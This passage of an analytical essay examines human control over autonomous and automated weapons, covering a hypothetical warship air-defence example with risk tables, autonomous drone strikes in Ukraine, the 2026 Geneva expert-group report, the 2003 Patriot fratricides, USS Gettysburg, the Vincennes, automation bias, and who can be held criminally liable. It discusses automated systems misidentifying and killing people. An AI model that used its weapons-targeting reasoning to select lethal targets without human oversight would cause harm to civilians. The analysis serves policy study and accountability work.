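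At 11:30, in the fourth hour, a neighbouring country opens an airliner route across the northern part of the circle. The route comes no closer than 30 km to the warship.

| Fact | What the captain knew at 08:00 | The situation at 11:45 |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners | None, because the airspace was closed | One every five minutes |
| Friendly aircraft | One helicopter, staying on deck until 15:00 | No change |
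| Merchant ships | Eleven at anchor | Twelve at anchor |
| Threat | Warning of an attack that morning | Headquarters withdrew the warning at 10:00 |
| Objects likely to meet the rule | Missiles | Missiles, and airliners whose signal fails |

Airliners cruise at about 250 metres a second, so only their civilian signal now keeps the system from firing at them. Suppose the ship fails to pick up that signal from one airliner in 100. Thirty airliners will cross the circle before 14:00, so the chance that the system fires at at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. That chance was practically zero when the captain made the decision. There is also less reason to take any risk now, because headquarters no longer expects an attack.

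Whether the captain did anything wrong at 08:00 depends on what was foreseeable. If the neighbouring country had announced the night before that it would open the route, the captain should have ended the activation at 11:30 or changed the rule. If the news came without warning, the original decision may have been lawful, and the question is whether anyone on board was checking aviation notices. An officer who read the notice at 11:10 would have had twenty minutes to suspend the automatic mode, and could have done so without watching individual targets. The crew needed a list of the facts the activation depended on and someone responsible for noticing when any of them changed.

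If nobody notices, the operating limits determine how much harm the mistake can do.

| Operating limit | Airliners exposed | Chance of firing at one or more | Cost to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours, 40 km | 30 | 26% | None |
| Duration: the mode ends each hour unless the captain rechecks the facts | 6 | 6% | An officer's time every hour |
| Area: 25 km instead of 40 | 0 | 0% | A missile at 850 m/s takes 29 s to reach the ship from the edge, instead of 47 s |
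| Target type: minimum speed of 350 m/s | Almost none | Almost 0% | No automatic defence against slower missiles |
| Number: the system pauses after one engagement | Up to 30 | 26% | A second missile may get through |

The smaller area looks like the best choice only because the route happened to pass outside it, which the captain could not have known at 08:00. It would also leave merchant ships near the edge of the anchorage less well protected. Time limits help against a wider range of surprises because they prompt the captain to reassess the situation, whatever has changed. But they work only if the captain does reassess it, and by the fourth uneventful renewal, pressing the button may have become a habit.

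Limiting the number of engagements becomes valuable if the ship's receiver breaks down, though it seems useless in the table because it does nothing for the first airliner. With the receiver broken, every airliner on the route would meet the rule, instead of one in 100, and a system that paused after each engagement would shoot down one before a person had to intervene. The same limit could be fatal to the ship if ten missiles were fired at it together, so a captain might reasonably apply it only to objects at airliner height.

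The ICRC proposes a stricter limit on target types. It would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, warships, radars and tanks. These objects are still military hours after the commander switches the weapon on. But a civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers is a lawful target only while the army is using it that way, so a weapon programmed to attack such trucks could easily hit one full of fleeing civilians.

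### When activation is the last human act

The captain at the anchorage could at least switch the system off. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a case from about two years earlier in which the people involved seem to have played no part after the launch. Ten autonomous drones flew into a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two combatants, probably the first time autonomous drones had killed anyone. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI identified the targets and that, once the drones were launched at a chosen area, "we know everything will be dead" there.

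Choosing the area therefore meant choosing the targets. If the people who launched the drones had good evidence that only enemy fighters would be in the field when the drones arrived, their decision resembled an order to shell a trench, in that they made the judgement and the drones carried it out. If they lacked that evidence, nobody could correct the mistake when a medic or a farmer walked into view. Kokhanovskyy did not say in his remark how much they knew or how long the drones searched. Even when a field contains only soldiers, some of them may surrender after the launch.

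A narrower instruction does not always prevent such harm. In July 2026 a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and forensic analysis showed that it had no link to a human operator during its flight. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz stresses that the operators selected a category of target, not a specific victim. That is true, but on this account the drone crashed before reaching its target, as an ordinary missile can, so the deaths may owe more to bad navigation than to autonomous target selection.

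His argument about evidence is more persuasive. When jamming cuts off contact with a drone, nobody may be able to establish what its sensors detected, even after the strike. Investigators then have to rely mainly on what people knew and chose before the launch.

Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, wants commanders to make those earlier choices in more detail. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Carey proposes dividing the battlefield into small map cells. A commander would rate each cell for risk and set the level of autonomy allowed there for a fixed period. The drone would carry the map and a clock so that, even without a radio link, it would switch to its most restrictive mode whenever it crossed a boundary or the period ran out. Armies already use similar areas, called "kill boxes", in which fire is permitted for a limited time.

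The map's great advantage is that every boundary would have an author, a rating and an expiry time, so investigators could ask who drew it and on what evidence. But a drone without a radio cannot be updated if a cell changes halfway through the period. Carey accepts that keeping the map right as the battle moves is "the real work". At Bakhmut the field might have been a single cell, and the attack's lawfulness would still have depended on whether somebody had rated that cell correctly.

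### What states agreed in Geneva

States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. An expert group of these states adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September 2026.

The report contains a non-binding working characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, which states may still change. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to the United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said that whether a system is covered depends on its capability, regardless of its intended purpose. The American directive, by contrast, can exempt a weapon because of how the Pentagon intends to use it. Under the UN wording, a gun with an automatic mode would seem to qualify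 even if its crew always fired it by hand.

A weapon still fits this characterisation if people set its target parameters. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, already contained this principle, and the final version clarifies it. In den Bosch explained that a weapon is still autonomous if people choose a category of objects and the system decides which of them to attack. This does not apply if people have themselves chosen a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. The captain at the anchorage chose only a category. So did the people at Bakhmut, unless they had already identified the soldiers in the field as a group.

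The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways for states to secure it. States should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, the same four limits as in the anchorage example. They should also have a person assess the legal obligations, prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters, and make sure it can be deactivated or will disable itself. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* records that the group's 2023 report had already called for limits on target types, duration and scope.

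Several provisions changed or disappeared over the following months.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | What happened by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | The chair described the final requirement as "control and human judgment" |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Narrowed to humanitarian law |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
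| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | References removed |
| Manufacture and transfer | States shall refrain if a weapon cannot comply with the law | Paragraph removed |
| Target type | Military objects only | Gone by the July draft |
| Predictability and explainability | Not mentioned | Added by June, then removed |

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. However, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because some delegations rejected the treaty-like word "shall", while the weaker "should" might have diluted existing duties. The limit to military objects had been removed earlier.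 Before the final session, the ICRC asked, without success, for a version of it to be restored to the July draft, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

The loss of predictability matters most for activation, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do cannot judge its possible strikes in advance. Some of its substance survives. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that In den Bosch, presenting the report a week later, described a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

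### Five readings of human control

In den Bosch asked delegations in 2025 whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a system selects and engages its target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces the question. The final report contained no common answer.

Türkiye stated on the day of adoption that the references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. It added that the references create no new legal standard, and that systems may act autonomously within parameters a person has authorised beforehand. On this reading, the captain's decision at 08:00 could be enough, as long as existing law was satisfied.

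The United States objected to the word "control". In March 2026 its delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The final word order, in which "human" describes only the judgement, may reflect this objection. American policy calls for "appropriate" levels of judgement, which vary with the weapon and the mission. A defence against drones might need less human input during use than an attack drone over a city.

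Russia says human control is important but wants each state to decide the forms and methods of that control. It told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. If each state interprets a rule for itself, outsiders have little basis for criticising a commander.

The ICRC asks for much more: strict operating limits, no civilians in the area, and a person who supervises the weapon and can stop it in time. It would have expected the captain to suspend the automatic mode by 11:30. Campaigners go furthest in linking control to blame. Stop Killer Robots says in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch both want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, which would rule out an attack like the one at Bakhmut.

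Türkiye is probably right that control need not be constant and direct. The December draft relied largely on limits that people set beforehand. It is harder to say how large an area and how long a period one decision can cover, and neither the draft nor states' positions on the final report give a figure. Sari would rather leave the details to states than have them agree on a shallow definition. That is sensible for a weapon that may be safe for only ten minutes in a strait but for a week in mid-ocean. Under this approach, however, an officer who activates a system for far too long may have broken no specific limit unless the officer's own government has set one.

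### Two more years of talks

The treaty's member states met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report, and on 21 November they agreed to continue. According to Jurist, the expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Because the treaty works by consensus, any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting, called the agreement to hold talks a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Some observers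 and former military officials think states should be ready to negotiate in a forum where a few opponents could not stop the rest. For now, a commander deciding how long to leave an automatic weapon switched on has to rely on the existing law of war and their own government's orders.

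## What a supervising operator can do in the seconds left

Once a commander has switched on an automatic mode, the last human check is the crew at the screens, who can stop the machine if it picks the wrong target. Governments rely heavily on this check. The American exemption from senior review, for example, covers defensive weapons only if someone supervises them. The check's value depends on what the crew can see, what they can change and how long they have. The US Army's Patriot, which defends against aircraft and missiles, is unusually well documented because it shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

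### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van, from which two people ran the engagements in 2003. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

| | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
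|---|---|---|
| What the computer does | Picks out and ranks threats | Picks out threats and fires at them |
| If nobody acts | Nothing fires | The system fires |
| What the operator can do before launch | Approve the shot | Halt the engagement |
| What the operator can do after launch | Abort the missile in flight | Abort the missile in flight |

These modes concern only the decision to fire. Identifying the object comes first and has its own manual and automatic settings, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) explain in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. In the manual setting, an operator labels each radar track as friendly, unknown or hostile, based on its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an identification signal. In the automatic setting, the computer applies the label. A crew in semi-automatic mode may therefore be approving a shot at something that only the computer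 has identified.

The operator sees a symbol on a display, not an aircraft. To doubt the symbol, the operator needs information from another source, such as a headquarters that knows where friendly aircraft are flying.

In automatic mode, the operator can do little except stop the shot. Hawley calls the places where a person can influence what the computer does next "decision leverage points," and he found very few in Patriot. Its automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, whereas an Aegis crew can set different rules for different threats.

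### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an identification signal. The descending jet matched its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew saw a symbol showing such a missile coming straight at them. They queried the track and got no reply. They then fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

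Because of several earlier failures, the crew had little reason to doubt the symbol. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit showed no warning. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have reflected the threat from Iraq.

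The sources disagree about how much time the crew had. The British inquiry puts it at about a minute and finds that, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. Suppose an operator needs 5 seconds to take in an alert, 10 to query the track again and 20 to ask the crew of the next battery what they see. Those 35 seconds fit into a minute, but in less than 10 seconds the operator can only look at the symbol and decide whether to act on it. Waiting would also have seemed dangerous to people who believed a missile was about to hit them.

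US Central Command found no negligence. The crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's embrace of automatic operation. But according to the British account, the crew launched the missile, and Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the wrong target in semi-automatic mode. If the Tornado shootdown was one of these, requiring a person's approval did not prevent it.

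### The launchers on standby

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted another check before the system fired again. Units left it in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18 jets were flying back to their aircraft carrier over central Iraq. Combining Hawley's account with the Central Command findings in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives roughly this sequence:

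1. A Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the command centre also designated the track as a missile.
2. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front reported a missile too and concluded that it was the target.
3. The reports seemed to confirm one another, and everyone became more confident.
4. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."
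5. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become available fired.
6. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the expected target. It found one of the jets and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The accounts differ on what caused the mistake and whether there was an order to fire. Central Command says the operators mistook the jet itself for a missile and the command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. Hawley says electromagnetic interference had created a false track and the tactical director only wanted to prepare. Central Command released only a summary, which may have described the order to bring launchers to ready as an order to fire because it had that effect. Hawley led the Army laboratory's later study of the shootdowns, so his more detailed account deserves considerable weight.

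If Hawley is right, nobody made a conscious decision to fire. Under the standby arrangement, an order to prepare activated the system, and a supposed target was already on the screen. The director either did not know the order would do this or forgot it under pressure. Commanders had added a human check, but they had put it in a control meant for another purpose, and the control's name did not indicate its new function.

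The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe. Hawley explains in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that it prevents automatic firing, as standby had done, but requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. This separates being ready to fire from agreeing to fire, as commanders had originally wanted.

### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among eleven ballistic missile engagements, or 18%. His 2007 report breaks this down into nine real ballistic missiles and the two jets. (The label is slightly loose, because the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.)

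The same shootdowns were a very small share of friendly flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition sorties during the campaign. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. It also engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage. The board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success.

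An operator who trusted every engagement would have been right nine times out of eleven, but all nine successes were against ballistic missiles. The one engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile was a mistake. One case proves little, but it suggests that a crew should not trust the computer's identification of one kind of target just because the computer has been right about another.

A hypothetical example shows when operator review is worthwhile. Suppose the operator stops half of the wrong engagements but also one in ten of the right ones. If the system targets nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, the operator saves one aircraft and lets through 0.9 missiles on average. In a raid of 100 missiles with the same two aircraft, the operator still saves one aircraft but lets through ten missiles. An expert who stops 90% of the wrong engagements and only 1% of the right ones would save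 1.8 aircraft in either case, and let through about 0.1 missiles in the small attack and one in the raid.

This supports Hawley's view that automatic operation is sometimes necessary, especially against a large missile attack. It also means that putting a person at the controls achieves little unless they can tell a wrong alert from a right one.

### Logic from a nuclear war

Hawley traces the shootdowns back to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. An engineer at the company that built Patriot told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from that system. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when the Army would have accepted almost any risk of a mistaken shot. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and objects are much easier to misidentify.

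When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it knew about this problem and told crews not to use the automatic mode. During the 1991 Gulf War, it used that mode against Iraqi Scuds because the missiles left too little time for people to handle each step. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but nothing went badly wrong, and the Army came out of the war very confident in the system. By 2002, its official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to Kahn and colleagues.

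Over roughly the same period, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training and tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but the results did not reach the people training the crews. The crews practised set drills and learned to trust the computer. The Army's own inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

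Even a well-trained crew would have struggled to stay alert. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The operator has little to do while watching a machine that is usually right, and must then understand an unfamiliar situation almost at once. Hawley considers it unreasonable to expect people to do this reliably.

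Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he had warned the Army about automatic operation in 1992 and the shootdowns seemed to prove him right. But the Defense Science Board also criticised the largely automatic operation and the training to trust the software, and it called for more control by operators. It emphasised equipment more than he does. The identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and air-defence units did not share enough information. Even a better-trained crew would have received no signal from the Tornado.

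Improvement was slow. Hawley reports that in tests of new software a few years after the war, crews still shot at simulated friendly aircraft far too often. In 2017 he wrote that such errors still occurred when a test departed from the script.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is excessive reliance on an automated system. It can cause errors of omission, when people fail to act because the machine has not alerted them, or errors of commission, when they follow the machine's wrong instruction. Kahn and colleagues use the Patriot missile system as an example of errors of commission.

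Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested whether people defer to a machine's advice in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Volunteers briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of them and decide whether to fire a simulated missile at it. A robot commented on each choice. Its advice was random, but the volunteers changed their minds in most of the cases where it disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They were not trained operators and faced no incoming missile, but a Patriot crew had much better reasons to trust its system than the volunteers had to trust the robot.

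That also makes it harder to call the crew that fired on the Tornado biased. Their computer reported a missile, the identification query went unanswered, and they had no wider picture of the airspace to compare with this evidence. Anyone reasoning carefully from it might have fired. The mistake was that the Army had taught them to trust the computer's classification too much, and they had no way to check it during that minute.

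Operators can also trust a machine too little. In 1988, an American crew shot down an airliner even though its Aegis system had correctly shown the plane climbing. Telling crews to be more sceptical will not help if they then disregard correct information. Hawley wants them to learn through experience when to trust the system and when to check it.

### The recommended reprimand

According to Hawley, an Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director in the F-18 case for failing to abort the interceptor after launch. The board thought there had been enough evidence to abort it. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, so it is unclear whether the director was ever reprimanded.

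Hawley thought the criticism was undeserved. He accused the board of hindsight bias, the tendency to think a fact was obvious at the time because its importance is clear now. The investigators knew the object was a jet and could pick out every clue pointing that way. The director had several reports of a missile and only moments to act. In Hawley's view, the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

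The board's position has some merit. A person who directs missile batteries should know what an order to bring launchers to ready will do, and a reprimand is much lighter than a criminal conviction. If the Army had trained its directors on the standby arrangement and this one had ignored the training, some blame would be fair. But commanders had introduced the arrangement only days before, in the middle of a war, and Hawley describes the training as generally poor. Fair blame would also have to include the people who chose the arrangement and those who had neglected the training.

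Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). She compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the institutions behind it, even though the operator may have had very little control. Her examples include the reactor operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

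The F-18 case fits her argument closely. The faults Hawley describes had built up over decades through the work of designers, testers, trainers and commanders. Many of these people had probably left their jobs by 2003, and none had done anything as visible as giving the last order. It is easier to single out one officer who failed to press a button than to divide blame among hundreds of people who each made a defensible decision.

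The Tornado case fits Elish's account less well, because the American investigation cleared the crew. White's father, a former combat pilot, told the Post that he did not hold the operators responsible for the second shootdown. White's widow sued Raytheon, which made the missile, in 2007, according to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database. Institutions can resist the strong tendency Elish describes, but clearing the operator does not in itself make anyone else accountable.

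### Stopping the second mistake

Defenders of supervised operation can concede much of this and still reply that an operator may be unable to prevent the first wrong engagement but can prevent later ones. If a faulty rule matches every aircraft on a certain route, an unsupervised weapon will keep firing at them until it runs out of missiles.

The benefit depends on how quickly someone intervenes. If an aircraft that meets the faulty rule arrives every m minutes and people need t minutes to stop the system, it will make roughly 1 + t/m wrong engagements. In the earlier example, the warship's broken receiver exposes an airliner every five minutes. If the crew understands the problem within four minutes, one airliner is lost, but with nobody watching, up to thirty could be lost in the remaining two and a half hours. That difference is a strong reason to keep a person at the controls, even though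 losing one airliner is still a failure.

The events of 2003 only partly support this reply. The pause after the Tornado shootdown led commanders to adopt the standby arrangement, which contributed to the second shootdown. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. They launched nothing more during the campaign, so the restriction did prevent further mistakes. But getting permission to fire at a ballistic missile would often have taken too long, and Hawley considers it lucky that no more came.

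People also need to realise they have made a mistake. Hawley doubts that the crew who fired at the F-18 ever knew for certain what they had hit, since their screens had shown a missile. In that situation the warning has to come from outside, perhaps from a pilot or another radar, and reach someone who can stop the firing.

### The Gettysburg

After 2003 the US Army tested a larger command post for Patriot battalions, similar in concept to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, so that more people would help decide whether to fire. In December 2024 the crew of such a centre, on the cruiser USS Gettysburg, fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea. People made the decision to fire, and the Navy's investigation, quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, attributes the shots to the captain.

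The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group of warships it was meant to protect. Its equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had repeatedly failed, but the sailors on duty did not know it was faulty that night. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the data link that shared aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew were expecting Houthi missiles and believed all friendly aircraft had landed. They mistook a jet returning to its carrier for an anti-ship missile, and the captain fired. The two people in the jet ejected and survived.

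About a minute later the ship fired at a second jet, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind it. Someone had already called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the officer on watch for the whole group did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, and TWZ reports that calls to stop were ignored or unheard. With jets a minute apart, a five-minute delay could have exposed six of them to fire. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

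As in the Tornado case, the crew expected a missile, a friendly aircraft seemed to send no valid signal, and the crew lacked the shared picture that could have corrected them. Requiring a human decision did not remove these problems, because the captain relied on the same kind of information that a computer would have used. The jets' ordinary approach to their own carrier should have been a clue, and a person is better placed to detect it than a system following a preset rule. But the people in the centre had lost track of which aircraft were still in the air.

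Investigators held that the decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent". Blaming the captain is fairer than blaming the tactical director of 2003, because the captain meant to fire and commanded the crew. Investigators also believed the captain could have understood and reduced the problems with the equipment and the crew's skills. The Navy removed Captain Justin Hodges from command the following month.

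But the investigators also found that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shooting, and the Navy found that the identification problem affected other ships. It has since spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he failed to assess the combined risk from poor equipment and limited proficiency. The Navy's short public account, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists poor joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion as causes, but leaves out the faulty identification equipment.

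A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken action against all the operators involved. The Navy has kept the penalties secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone faced consequences for sending the ship into combat with equipment that had been failing for weeks.

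## Who answers for a wrong engagement

When a weapon hits the wrong target, investigators usually start with the person who acted last and work backwards. How far back they go largely decides who gets the blame. The Navy removed the captain of the Gettysburg, and an Army board wanted to reprimand the Patriot director in the 2003 case, but neither case led to any known penalty for the people who had designed or bought the equipment.

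### Faults that begin with the software contract

In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that investigators of military accidents tend to stop tracing causes too early. Two older theories dominate the study of such accidents. On one view, accidents are bound to happen in systems so complex and tightly linked that a small fault spreads before anyone understands it. On the other, well-run organisations with experienced crews can prevent them. Ding objects that both theories start when a system enters service, after most of the decisions that affect its safety have been made. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that places 70 to 90 percent of those decisions in the concept stage.

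The Pentagon has usually bought software in a fixed order. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and troops try it near the end. By then, changing a basic feature is slow and expensive, so confusing displays and known faults remain. The contractor may also never learn how crews will use the system. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because its computer lost precision after running for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long.

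Ding examines four cases: the USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner in 1988, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker in 2017, and the American evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Ding reconstructs each event step by step and asks which theory best fits the sequence. The evidence includes declassified documents, archived discussions among computer specialists, and interviews with people who built and tested the systems. Scholars often use the three accidents to illustrate the older theories, so they are a fairly demanding test for a new one.

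On the McCain, touch screens let sailors at different stations take control of the steering and of separate propellers. The crew lost track of who controlled what, and ten sailors died. When the Navy modernised the system, it did not consult its own experts on how people use machines. After the accident, it dismissed the ship's top officers but held nobody to account for the software. In Kabul, by contrast, an Air Force unit called Kessel Run had developed the flight-planning software with constant feedback from its users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team fixed it within 12 hours.

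Ding's four cases are good evidence that early design decisions contribute to accidents, but weaker evidence of how much. All four are American, and Kabul was a single operation with software that did not control weapons. Ding also includes no system that the Pentagon bought in the old way and that then worked well for years. Aegis might be such a system, since its crews have shot down one airliner in more than forty years at sea.

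### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, was inside Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, fighting Iranian speedboats. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and headed across the strait for Dubai. The cruiser's radar operators mistook it for an F-14 fighter. About four minutes after the plane appeared on the radar, Captain Will Rogers allowed the crew to fire. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. People made the whole decision, because Aegis was not in its automatic mode.

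Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner would, but several crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, blamed human error under stress. It concluded that the crew expected an attack and unconsciously fitted the evidence to that expectation.

Ding points to the display, which gave the aircraft's altitude but did not show whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to compare readings over time, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the main contractor, RCA, had served on ships with similar systems during the Vietnam War. In the 1970s he argued unsuccessfully for an indicator that would show the change in altitude.

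A third explanation involves radar track numbers. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway found that Aegis may have automatically changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131 and given 4474 to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have received accurate data about an aircraft that was descending. These explanations can all be partly true. Jaffe is recalling events from memory and has an interest in having been right, but Dotterway also blames the way Aegis presented information to its operators.

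Nobody was punished. Fogarty recommended a single letter of censure, for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected it. The Navy later awarded Rogers the Legion of Merit for his time in command. The official report refers to Rogers more than 70 times in 153 pages and never mentions RCA. Three weeks after the shootdown, congressional auditors published a report criticising the Navy's tests of Aegis, in which crews could often guess when and from where a simulated attack would come. The auditors had finished their interviews months before the shootdown, so their criticism was not based on hindsight.

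### What a criminal court would need to prove

An inquiry can spread fault over a hundred people, but a criminal court must convict particular individuals, and for serious crimes it must usually prove what they were thinking. The International Criminal Court (ICC) generally requires intent and knowledge, meaning that the accused meant to cause the harm or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Recklessness, or knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, is normally not enough there, although the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians. Many European legal systems have a related category, *dolus eventualis*, which covers someone who foresees a possible harm and accepts it. Seixas-Nunes (2022) gives this category special attention in *Accountability and Liability for the Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems* because it might apply where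 nobody wanted the harm. Negligence, the failure to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen, is rarely a war crime, but military and national courts can punish it.

These differences matter in the earlier anchorage example, where leaving the automatic mode on created a 26% chance of firing at an airliner. If the captain knew about the new air route, intent would still be hard to prove, because 26% is far from certainty. Recklessness would be much easier to prove, because headquarters had already withdrawn its warning of an attack. If the captain never read the aviation notice, a court could probably find negligence at most.

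An engineer may be nearly certain that a weapon will eventually kill the wrong person. If the weapon wrongly fires at one in every 10,000 harmless aircraft, the ten ships in the earlier example would fire at a harmless aircraft about every 20 days. But international criminal law ties intent to a specific attack, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out, and the engineer does not know which aircraft the weapon will wrongly fire at, or when. There is a good reason for this limit, since some drivers are sure to die and every car designer could otherwise be guilty of homicide. But it also protects the people who know most about a weapon's error rate.

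Suppose retraining has raised the drone gun's score for light aircraft from 0.6 to 0.92, above the firing threshold of 0.9, and the gun shoots one down, killing two people.

| Person | What a prosecutor might try to prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Officer who set the threshold | Accepted that light aircraft would score above 0.9 | They scored 0.6 at the time |
| Engineer who retrained the network | Knew about the new score and released the software anyway | Never checked that type of aircraft |
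| Tester | Saw the failure and left it out of the report | The test recordings contained no such aircraft |
| Reviewing lawyer | Approved the gun knowing that its expected use would be unlawful | Reviewed an earlier version |
| Commander | Knew that light aircraft were nearby and that the gun might fire at them | Relied on the tests and approvals |
| Operator | Recognised the aircraft and had time to stop the gun | Had five seconds and saw only a symbol |

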